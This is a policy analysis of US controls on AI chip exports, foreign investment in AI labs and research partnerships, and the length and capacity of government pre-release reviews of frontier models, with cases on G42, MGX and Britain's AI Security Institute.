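G42 has accepted American security terms before. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a security agreement that they had developed with the American and Emirati governments. G42 had also reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its operations.

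CFIUS could not review that investment because an American company was buying a stake in a foreign one. The Biden administration had leverage because G42 wanted American chips, which needed licences. The 2024 arrangement therefore worked somewhat like a CFIUS mitigation agreement, with a major American company that had invested in G42 and had its own reasons to enforce the terms. But the governments did not publish the full agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it was.

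The July 2026 rule relies much less on conditions of this kind. In May 2025 a licensing officer could refuse a shipment if G42 broke a promise. Since July 2026 the government has had to remove G42 from the approved list instead, which is slower.

### The new rule on rented computing

*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that after Trump eased G42's access to chips, critics warned that the company's computing power could end up being rented to Beijing. BIS addressed much of this concern with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

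BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. An Nvidia H200 chip scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, which is a small cluster by the standards of companies that train frontier models.

Suppose a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents 200 H200 chips in one data centre and 600 in another that shares its workload. Neither site reaches the licensing threshold alone, but BIS counts linked data centres together, and 800 chips exceed it. The operators need a licence even if the subsidiary rents through an intermediary, or if they bought the chips years earlier for other customers, because the rule also covers a change of use. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of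 online shops, can qualify for an exemption.

G42 and Core42 would apparently need this licence too. In July BIS noted that its approved list does not override the section of the regulations on dangerous uses and users, and the remote-access control is in that section. The two companies can buy any number of chips without asking permission, but they could not freely rent a large share of them to a Chinese lab.

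The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded the AI diffusion rule, including its control on exporting closed model weights, which officials had never enforced. Renting American chips to a Chinese company may therefore need a licence, but no licensing category specifically covers copying an American lab's weights to a server in Abu Dhabi. A CFIUS-style committee would have had to consider both.

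Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority to regulate rented computing. BIS had long advised that cloud computing was outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS now says that its October 2023 rule already barred these rentals. Data centre companies that relied on the earlier advice could therefore face penalties for past business, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims significant but contestable.

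BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as evidence that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. A committee with recorded votes would have given BIS a formal way to object before it had to enforce the rule, though it would not have prevented the disagreement.

### What Congress may add

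The strongest proposal for outside review is the AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Under the version first introduced in the House, the Commerce Department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences for China, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

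Congress has a similar power over major arms sales, but its record is discouraging because the President can veto a joint resolution. In 2019 Congress voted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. The 30-day notice could still help, because officials would have a reason to document their decision if they knew that committees would read the licence. But it would apply only to sales to China and similar countries, so it would not have given Congress a say over the campus in Abu Dhabi.

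The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would give BIS the authority WilmerHale thinks it may lack, but only over remote use that poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends unless the Senate also passes it.

Supporters of chip controls have therefore turned to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had written its own. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. According to Kasanmascheff, as of 23 November a proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, while the House version had no comparable provision.

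Negotiators then went much further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding three measures to the final bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would now block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and limit remote access. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. The White House could still press for changes, and lobbying led by Nvidia got a similar measure removed in 2025.

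Of the three measures, location tracking would matter most for a campus like Stargate UAE, because it could show whether chips had left the building, though not who was using them. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called such mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use software that tracks its processors for government audits. The announcement weakens the objection for Nvidia's chips, but it doesn't show that the software would work if an owner tried to deceive it.

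### Lost sales, Chinese suppliers and duplicate licensing

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the three measures with a 1998 law he voted for. The law reclassified commercial satellites as munitions after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts so that their customers could avoid the American rules, and the American satellite industry suffered. He fears that foreign customers will likewise choose Chinese AI chips, and that American companies will lose the sales that pay for research.

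The satellite example is good evidence that export rules can create competitors, but it may overstate the near-term danger for AI chips. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. The UAE could not easily have built Stargate with other hardware. The former congressman also cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI processors in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But Huawei shipped those processors inside China, where Washington already limits the competition, so the figure is weak evidence of what customers in Malaysia or the Gulf would choose.

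A slow review of deals in friendly countries could cost Nvidia much more than a complete ban on advanced chips for China. Nvidia tells investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Customers in friendly countries are still buying. The November rule reduces the cost of reviews by exempting American-headquartered companies operating in the five newly controlled countries. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones and may annoy the governments there.

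Uncertain rules may drive customers away faster than strict ones. G42 received licence-free access for less than nine months, under a condition with no clear definition, while data centres take years to build and pay off. A committee that gave the campus a long approval, with clear conditions and grounds for ending it, would offer the UAE more certainty than the July rule, even if the conditions were tougher.

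The complaint about duplication is partly right. Adding a committee to the present system would make a company explain the same chips separately to licensing officers, the exports programme and the committee. The defence bill could also create a second set of remote-access rules, in addition to those BIS issued in November. Congress could avoid this by making the committee's approval replace individual licences for deals above a certain size. BIS expects the July rule to eliminate about 50 applications a year, but it estimates the paperwork savings at only $950. Companies building a campus would benefit far more from a single decision on a known date.

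## How would foreign investment in AI labs and research partnerships be reviewed?

Beyond the Abu Dhabi campus, the United Arab Emirates has ties to American AI through MGX, an investment company that G42 helped create. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Officials are concerned about four kinds of AI partnership: foreign investment in American labs, American investment in foreign AI companies, joint research by scientists in different countries, and testing of unreleased models by foreign governments. CFIUS can review some of the foreign investment, and a separate Treasury programme restricts American investment in China. Joint research has no dedicated review process, and the administration has not published its rules for sharing models.

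### When CFIUS can review a minority stake

CFIUS can review some foreign investments that do not give the investor control of an American company. Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program* explains that the committee can review a smaller stake if the company works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, and the investor gets certain rights. Under the law, any one of these rights is enough, however small the stake: access to the company's private technical information; a seat or observer's place on the board, or the power to nominate someone; or a role in decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data beyond voting as a shareholder.

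Suppose a foreign fund buys 3 percent of an American lab in one of the sensitive categories:

| What the fund gets with its shares | Can CFIUS review the purchase? |
|---|---|
| Quarterly financial reports | No |
| A non-voting observer on the board | Yes |
| Private briefings on how the lab trains its next model | Yes |
| A say in how the lab stores its users' personal data | Yes |

An AI lab may fall into a sensitive category for reasons that have little to do with its models. The definition of critical technology relies mainly on export control lists, and BIS has rescinded its control on closed model weights, so owning a frontier model does not clearly qualify a lab. A lab might qualify through encryption instead. Heifetz and Grotto point out that almost any company with its own software risks having it classed as an encryption item, even when another firm supplies the encryption. A lab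 could also qualify because users have typed health or financial details into its chatbot.

Many foreign investors keep their stakes below 10 percent, according to Heifetz and Grotto, because CFIUS generally does not treat a purely passive purchase of 10 percent or less as a takeover. They argue that this makes it harder for start-ups to raise money, including start-ups that might later help the military. Security officials might be content with that result if investors also give up the rights that would let them learn the company's secrets.

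### Abu Dhabi's stake in Anthropic

MGX joined a $65 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). G42 and the Emirati sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched MGX in 2024, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. Qatar's sovereign fund has also invested in Anthropic, which at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) contrasts the company's warnings about repressive governments with Abu Dhabi's part-ownership.

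The whole round was less than 7 percent of Anthropic, so MGX could not have reached 10 percent through this purchase alone. CFIUS's power to review the purchase therefore depends on what MGX received with the shares. If MGX got only financial reports, the committee probably has no jurisdiction, even though the fund's chairman directs a foreign state's security policy. If it got a board observer or technical briefings, CFIUS could review the deal. The committee keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

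A review could have considered that MGX owns parts of three rival labs and, with information rights in each, could compare plans that the labs hide from one another. It could also have considered a warning that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim noted in a February letter about another Emirati investment. US intelligence had long warned that G42 may have provided technology to help China's military, according to The Straits Times' *Senate Democrats seek probe of reported UAE stake*. But a passive shareholder has no access to model weights, and the UAE would risk losing its supply of American chips if officials caught it stealing. The Commerce Department seems to trust MGX. In July it said it would "favorably review" licence applications involving the fund for chips and servers bound for the UAE, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

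The case also shows a weakness in giving the President the final decision. MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. Warren and Kim's letter asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs CFIUS, whether the committee had to review a reported Emirati purchase of 49 percent of World Liberty. Trump's aides say he has handed over control of his businesses. Even so, if CFIUS sent him a case about MGX, he would be judging an investor that had done business with a company linked to his family, and no court could review his decision. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) warns of a similar conflict in model releases, where a President could hold back one company's model while letting a rival his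 family had invested in release its own.

CFIUS also has to know who the investor is. In February the same senators asked the Pentagon to review allegations that Chinese investors had secretly bought shares in SpaceX through companies in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Asked To Investigate Elon Musk's SpaceX For Chinese Ownership*. SpaceX had recently acquired xAI, so a hidden stake in SpaceX would also be a stake in a frontier lab. The senators relied on press reports and court testimony, which justify an inquiry but do not prove the allegations. In a case like this, CFIUS would need the ability to trace owners more than a longer list of reviewable deals.

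### What CFIUS looks for in AI deals

Mark Skerry, a lawyer at Simpson Thacher who advises clients on CFIUS, told MLex (2026) that the committee scrutinizes agentic AI most closely, meaning programs that plan and carry out a series of tasks. He said it is particularly interested in aerospace and defence, where start-ups now sell the Pentagon drones and cybersecurity tools. A company can attract attention even if it only supplies another company that builds military AI. Skerry also expects the committee to ask how AI selects what people see on social media, since a small change could influence public opinion.

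Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, said that companies are adding AI to almost every product, so the committee cannot easily treat it as a separate technology. His staff ask whether a biotechnology company trains its models on personal data, and how someone could turn a model into a weapon, perhaps combined with hypersonic missiles. They also examine data centres.

Most of these concerns predate AI. CFIUS has worried for years about who can access personal data or the software that runs critical infrastructure. Officials can investigate both by studying contracts, owners and access rights, whereas a release review would require them to measure what a model can do.

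The committee has also become more open about its general approach. In July 2026 it launched a website with a matrix of common security risks and example mitigation measures, according to the US Treasury Department's *Treasury Unveils Redesigned CFIUS Website*.

### The Known Investor programme

The Treasury is developing a faster route through CFIUS for foreign investors it already knows. To qualify, an investor would need to have submitted at least three deals to the committee in the past three years and expect to submit another within a year, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (2026). Past violations of CFIUS rules would disqualify an investor. Arnold & Porter's *Treasury Department Provides Additional Information & Requests Feedback* (2026) describes 15 proposed criteria on matters such as an investor's owners, where its directors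 are located, and how much of its research or manufacturing takes place in China, Russia and four other adversary countries.

Under a proposed Treasury programme, known investors would give CFIUS details of their ownership, funds and partners before any deal. They would still have to make any required filings, and the Treasury promises no particular outcome. But officials would be less likely to need a second-stage investigation, and a company comparing offers would know that CFIUS had already vetted the bidder. The Treasury tested the idea with several frequent filers in 2025 and asked for public comments in February 2026. An official expects the programme to start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

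The entry rule suits large asset managers better than many investors in AI labs. A fund that keeps its stakes passive may never file, so it would not have the three cases it needs to qualify. MGX would also have to satisfy officials about G42's history with China. CFIUS would therefore learn more about investors it already sees often, and little about those that hold small stakes in several labs.

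Two other proposals would change which investors get close attention. Heifetz and Grotto would loosen an exemption that lets some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom skip a mandatory filing. Few investors use it, partly because at least 75 percent of an investor's board must come from those countries. In *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF proposes a "white list" of approved countries so that officials can spend more time on China. It says that Chinese firms and state venture funds usually avoid CFIUS when they invest in American start-ups.

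ITIF also objects that CFIUS cannot stop a Chinese company from opening a new research centre in the United States. If a Chinese AI company rented an office in California and hired 50 engineers, it would not be acquiring an American business, so CFIUS would have no deal to review, though it might review the property if it stood near a military site. The administration's investment policy calls for officials to consider wider powers over such projects, including research facilities, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

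### American money in Chinese AI

The United States began restricting outbound investment long after it first restricted inbound investment. President Biden ordered the outbound programme in August 2023 because American investors can bring a Chinese company benefits besides money that help it succeed. The programme took effect on 2 January 2025. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months.

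Under the outbound programme, American investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, requires a notice to the Treasury, or falls outside the rules. The Treasury does not clear deals one by one the way CFIUS does, and a notice is not a request for permission.

The current rules for AI depend on a system's purpose and the computing used to train it. Americans may not invest in a Chinese developer of AI if the system is for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, or was trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must notify the Treasury of investments involving models trained with more than 10^23 operations or AI for some other uses, such as controlling robots. The prohibition threshold is lower, at 10^24 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

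In December 2025 Congress put the programme into statute by adding the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, to the Defense Production Act. The programme had previously rested on an executive order, which another President could have revoked. The statute also covers investments tied to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under its former government.

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules under the new law that would abolish the AI tiers. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that Americans could no longer make a covered investment in a company from these countries that develops any AI system, whatever its power or purpose. The proposal calls AI "super intelligence" because a September executive order told agencies to use that term, but the ban would also cover systems far less capable than frontier models. A company that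 extends the abilities of someone else's model would count as a developer.

Suppose an American venture fund wants to buy 5 percent of a Shanghai start-up that sells a customer-service agent built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If the start-up has trained no large model itself and serves only shops, the fund probably doesn't have to notify the Treasury today, but the proposed rule would forbid the purchase. The fund could still buy Alibaba shares on a stock exchange, because the exception for publicly traded securities would remain, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). This difference makes some sense, since a venture investor may advise the founders and introduce them to customers, while someone who buys listed shares usually does neither. But the rule would restrict investment in small companies more tightly than investment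 in the company whose model they use.

The Treasury argues that no single benchmark or threshold can now separate advanced models from others. Developers can improve a model with synthetic data and new methods after its main training, according to The National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*. That argument also weakens the case for Romney's bill and the FRONTIER Act, which rely on a computing threshold. The Treasury can avoid the problem by banning investment in every Chinese AI developer, but Congress could hardly require a review of every American model.

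A ban means officials don't have to judge each deal, but it would also stop harmless investments. The proposal would let investors ask the Treasury for confidential, non-binding feedback, according to The National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the law requires final rules by March 2027. The current rules apply in the meantime.

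### Joint research with China

The proposed investment rules would cover joint ventures and new facilities in China. If an American company and a Chinese AI developer formed a jointly owned research company, the ban would probably apply. The rules would not apply if their scientists only wrote papers together, because no investment would take place.

Export law also generally does not cover research that scientists intend to publish, so a professor in California and a colleague in Beijing do not need a licence to study cheaper ways to train a model. The deemed-export rule still applies if they share controlled technology.

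Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would go much further. It would ban Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese institutions, trading AI technology with China, or investing in Chinese AI. The Treasury's proposal would cover much of the same investment. The research ban would apply to projects on detecting tumours as well as those on missile guidance, because no committee would review them individually.

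A narrower approach would attach conditions to federal money. In 2025 the House added the SAFE Research Act to its defence bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborated with institutions tied to hostile governments, but negotiators left it out of the final law. ITIF proposes that companies with federal funding get approval before they move substantial operations, staff or intellectual property to China or accept Chinese investment. It also wants Congress to require CFIUS approval of joint ventures in China, but only if Japan, South Korea and the European Union adopt similar rules, since foreign competitors would otherwise take the business.

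The main argument for restrictions is that collaborators share failed experiments, unpublished code and practical skill that published papers leave out, which can save a rival lab months of work. The argument is strongest when the American partner contributes an unreleased model or a large computing cluster. BIS's November rule on rented computing covers foreign data centres, so it would not stop a Chinese partner from using a university's machines in the United States.

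The argument is weaker for ordinary academic work. A Chinese lab can read the finished paper. American researchers also learn from Chinese researchers, whose open models now compete with the best American ones. A general ban would also make it hard for American scientists to discuss accidents and safety methods with Chinese colleagues, although both governments agreed in September to talk about AI incidents.

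### Sharing models with Britain's testers

In 2024, sharing models with Britain was uncontroversial. That April, the American and British governments agreed to develop safety tests together, and Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). Companies gave this access voluntarily.

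The June 2026 export order interrupted cooperation with allies. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, called the order "baffling" because it shut out close allies that already relied on Mythos for cybersecurity, while the administration was loosening controls on chips for China. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) argues that the order damaged the administration's own plan to spread American AI by making foreign governments more eager for systems they control.

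In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

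That policy looks less settled given De Zoete's statement, in the same letter, that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Officials may have finished their own review of Astra first or treated the two companies differently, but nobody outside the process can check.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. He credited talks with the American government but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

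The announcement did not settle Conner's question of whether the unpublished framework limits sharing with foreign governments. If officials count the British institute among the "other trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409, who get a model after the American government does, the September request would be an application of the order. Otherwise, the request had no published basis. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes access to frontier models as fragmented and ad hoc.

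Testing has continued. On 1 December the British institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed its hardest simulated cyberattack, and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The test had taken five months to build. American officials also benefit from such results, especially since their own testing centre has about one-eighth of the institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

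### Where a new review would help

The best argument for a new review is that CFIUS usually cannot examine arrangements that give foreign parties access without ownership. Congress could close this gap by requiring a review whenever a foreign party gets a frontier model's weights, private details of its training, or large amounts of computing power for a joint project. The review would not need to cover joint papers, student exchanges, or work on published models.

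Passive stakes need less review because a committee would have little to negotiate with a shareholder that has no special rights. A reporting requirement for foreign government holdings in frontier labs would let officials see when one state was investing in several competitors or gaining more rights in a lab, without delaying the investment.

The cost to universities would depend mostly on how clearly Congress defined which collaborations need review. Heifetz and Grotto estimate that more than 10,000 deals a year fall within CFIUS's jurisdiction, while the committee reviews 300 to 500. They think the largest cost probably falls on the thousands of parties that must work out whether the rules apply to them. A review of research partnerships could have the same effect. If Congress covered any "sensitive" AI collaboration, a university might have to check hundreds of projects to find two that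 needed a filing, and a professor with a small grant might drop a foreign partner to avoid the paperwork. A list of specific triggers would let most universities and professors see at once that they were exempt.

Testing by allied governments should be treated differently because delay can make it useless. The British institute can find flaws that American testers miss, and giving it access does not release the model to the public. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. If British testers had to wait through a 30-day American review that began with such a preview, they would receive the model after the public did. Letting both governments test at the same time would avoid this. American officials have a reasonable claim to see a dangerous cyber model early, since they may need to patch their own networks, so there could be an exception for a specific vulnerability they were still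 fixing.

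## Can a review finish before the model is out of date?

An AI company's newest model may be the best available for only a few weeks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was 49 days. Most of the proposed reviews would take longer than that.

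| Length of review | Where the figure comes from | Share of a 49-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Executive Order 14409; first period in Gottheimer's bill | 61% |
| 60 days | Gottheimer's bill with its extension | 122% |
| 90 days | Romney's bill | 184% |
| 120 days | A full CFIUS case with its extension | 245% |

A model is still useful after it loses first place. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch scored them at 155.6 and 155.9, each with a margin of uncertainty about ten points wide, so few customers would have noticed which one was ahead. Sometimes a company overtakes its own model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March and GPT-5.5 Pro 49 days later.

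A delay that applies equally to every company doesn't shorten anyone's lead either. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary lab, finishes a model on 1 March, and a rival finishes a better one on 19 April. Without reviews, Larkfield leads for 49 days. If officials review both models for 30 days, Larkfield launches on 31 March and the rival on 19 May, so Larkfield still leads for 49 days. The drawback is that customers get both models a month late.

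Unequal reviews would hurt Larkfield much more. If officials require a 30-day review only for Larkfield's model, its lead shrinks to 19 days. If that review takes 60 days, Larkfield launches on 30 April, 11 days after its rival. Companies therefore have as much reason to fear an unpredictable review as a long one.

### The bargaining over 90, 30 and 14 days

Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 that would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model, but he changed his mind a few hours beforehand. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, David Sacks had called him that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its AI race with China. Sacks had also begun to worry that a voluntary review could later become mandatory. His worry had some basis, since Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking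 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory.

Technology companies had pushed for a 14-day window, but officials were worried about Mythos. A longer window would have given them more time to patch vulnerable systems before attackers got a comparable model.

The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. The Straits Times' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* describes this as a compromise. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because labs could now comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He said the order was meant only for models with a large jump in cyber abilities, such as Mythos, not for each new version of an existing model.

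Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window only a "minor win" for the industry in an analysis for the lobbying firm BGR (2026). His reasons were that the rest of the order had hardly changed and that fears of a mandatory system remained.

The reported arguments were about competition and government control, and they give little idea of how long it takes to test a model. The companies' actions in 2026 are more useful evidence. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, close to the 14 that companies had asked for, although OpenAI had shown officials the models beforehand. Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from the public since April, longer than the 30 days in the order, while it worked on stronger safeguards.

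A 30-day review is also less disruptive if a company can plan for it. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that AI companies plan launches months in advance. George Ng, whose company makes content moderation software, told TechTarget that most business users would hardly notice the delay because existing models handle their documents well. He expected cybersecurity and defence customers to be more affected, though some of them could get the model early as trusted partners.

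### Would a delay help China?

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough test of Sacks's warning about China. They show that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. If every American release came 30 days later, the average public lead would fall to about six months. A 120-day delay would reduce it to about three months, and would have eliminated the lead when it was smallest.

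These estimates probably overstate the loss. American developers could keep using a model for their own research during the review, and the government would have access to it too. Chinese companies that train on the answers of American models could not copy one before its release. Sacks's warning is therefore a fairly weak argument against a 30-day review, but a much stronger one against a 120-day review.

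Long reviews also lose some of their security value. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. By the end of a 120-day review, anyone might be able to download a model about as capable as the one officials are holding back.

### How long CFIUS cases take

CFIUS conducts interagency reviews under statutory deadlines and publishes how long they take. According to its annual report for 2025, cases closed in the first stage, which has a 45-day limit, took an average of 45.4 days. Cases that went on to an investigation took a median of 91 days across both stages. About 55 percent of notices reached the second stage, roughly the same share as in the previous two years. The median investigated case therefore lasts nearly twice as long as the median AI model stays in first place.

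The law firm Fenwick observes that CFIUS generally uses all the time it has for a first-stage review, and that companies cannot predict which cases will go further. Officials also took an average of 30.1 days to assess short declarations, which have a 30-day limit. If an AI review with a 90-day limit worked the same way, many reviews would take the full 90 days, even for models that officials could have cleared in 40.

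Companies often wait longer than these figures suggest. Another law firm, Clifford Chance (2026), explains that CFIUS counts only the days when the legal clock is running, which excludes the time before it accepts a notice. In 2025, officials took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft notice and another 3.44 to accept the final version.

The official count also leaves out government shutdowns. The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, and two partial shutdowns in early 2026 brought the total to more than 120. If an AI law also paused its deadline during shutdowns, a model under review on 1 October would have lost most of a typical lead while nobody was examining it. If the deadline kept running and models were cleared by default when it passed, all the models under review could be released without a finished review. Congress could avoid both results by letting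 the reviewers work during a shutdown, as it does for some other security staff.

Withdrawing and refiling a notice adds time. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices in 2025 and refiled 51, or 25 percent of all notices. The rate was 18 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024, according to Latham & Watkins. In most withdrawals, CFIUS had told the companies that their deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. Each refiling counts as a new notice, so a deal that spends 91 days under one notice and 45 under the next appears as two cases of ordinary length, although the companies have waited at least 136 days.

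Companies formally choose to withdraw, but they often have little alternative if the committee is ready to send the case to the President. Similarly, on day 29 of a 30-day review, officials could tell an AI developer that they would probably object but might be able to resolve the problem if it resubmitted the model. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit the total time officials can spend on one model, including any resubmissions.

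The comparison with CFIUS has limits. A company buying a factory usually intends to keep it for years, so a three-month wait takes up only a small part of the investment's life. An AI model earns much of its money before a better one replaces it, so the same wait could take up a larger part of its earning period. But an agency reviewing AI models would see the same few developers repeatedly and could prepare for their next models, while many foreign buyers come to CFIUS only once.

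### The queue

Even a short review can take a long time if several companies submit models at once. The calculations below rest on assumptions, since nobody knows how many models a review would cover. Suppose developers submit 40 covered models a year, evenly spaced, and each review takes exactly 30 days. The average number under way is the number of submissions per day multiplied by the length of a review:

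40 ÷ 365 × 30 ≈ 3.3

At 60 days per review, the average doubles to about 6.6.

Forty a year is plausible if the law covers most major releases. Excluding the smallest models and the "Pro" versions, Epoch's table includes a dozen American models from 5 February to 9 June 2026, a rate of about 35 a year. If Sacks is right that the order covers only large jumps in ability, there might be five a year, and officials would have an average of 0.4 reviews under way and often none.

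If the agency has four teams that each test one model at a time, they can finish about 48 reviews a year when each takes 30 days. That is enough to keep up with 40 new models a year. If each review takes 60 days, the teams can finish only about 24, and the backlog grows by 16 models every year. Unless the agency also hires more testers, the growing backlog will eventually delay launches by much more than the extra 30 days of review.

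Actual model releases cluster in time. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark on the 8th, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on the 16th, xAI released Grok 4.3 Beta on the 17th and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on the 23rd. If the companies had submitted the models for review on those dates, while a difficult earlier case kept one of the four teams busy until June, the other three teams would have taken the first three models. GPT-5.5 would have waited until 8 May for a free team, and its 30-day review would have ended on 7 June, 45 days after OpenAI submitted it.

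The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to decide how many people to hire, estimates the chance that a developer would have to wait. It assumes that submissions arrive at random and that review times vary widely around an average of 30 days. With 40 submissions a year and four teams, about 64 percent of developers would find every team busy, and the average wait before testing began would be about 27 days. With six teams, only 14 percent would have to wait, and the average wait would be less than two days. A firm deadline would prevent very long reviews, so the real waits would probably be shorter, but spare teams would still reduce them.

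That spare capacity would look wasteful in a budget. Six teams would spend only about 55 percent of their time reviewing submitted models. They could spend the rest developing tests or studying models already on sale, but a budget office under pressure might still consider two of the teams expendable.

### What the remedies give up

**Default clearance** is the simplest protection against a slow agency. In the April example, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.5 on 23 May, after only 15 days of work by the testers. The developer would know the date by which it could launch, and officials would have a strong reason to ask for enough staff. But as Khan warned, the rule is weakest when the agency is busiest. A developer could exploit that by submitting a model just after several rivals.

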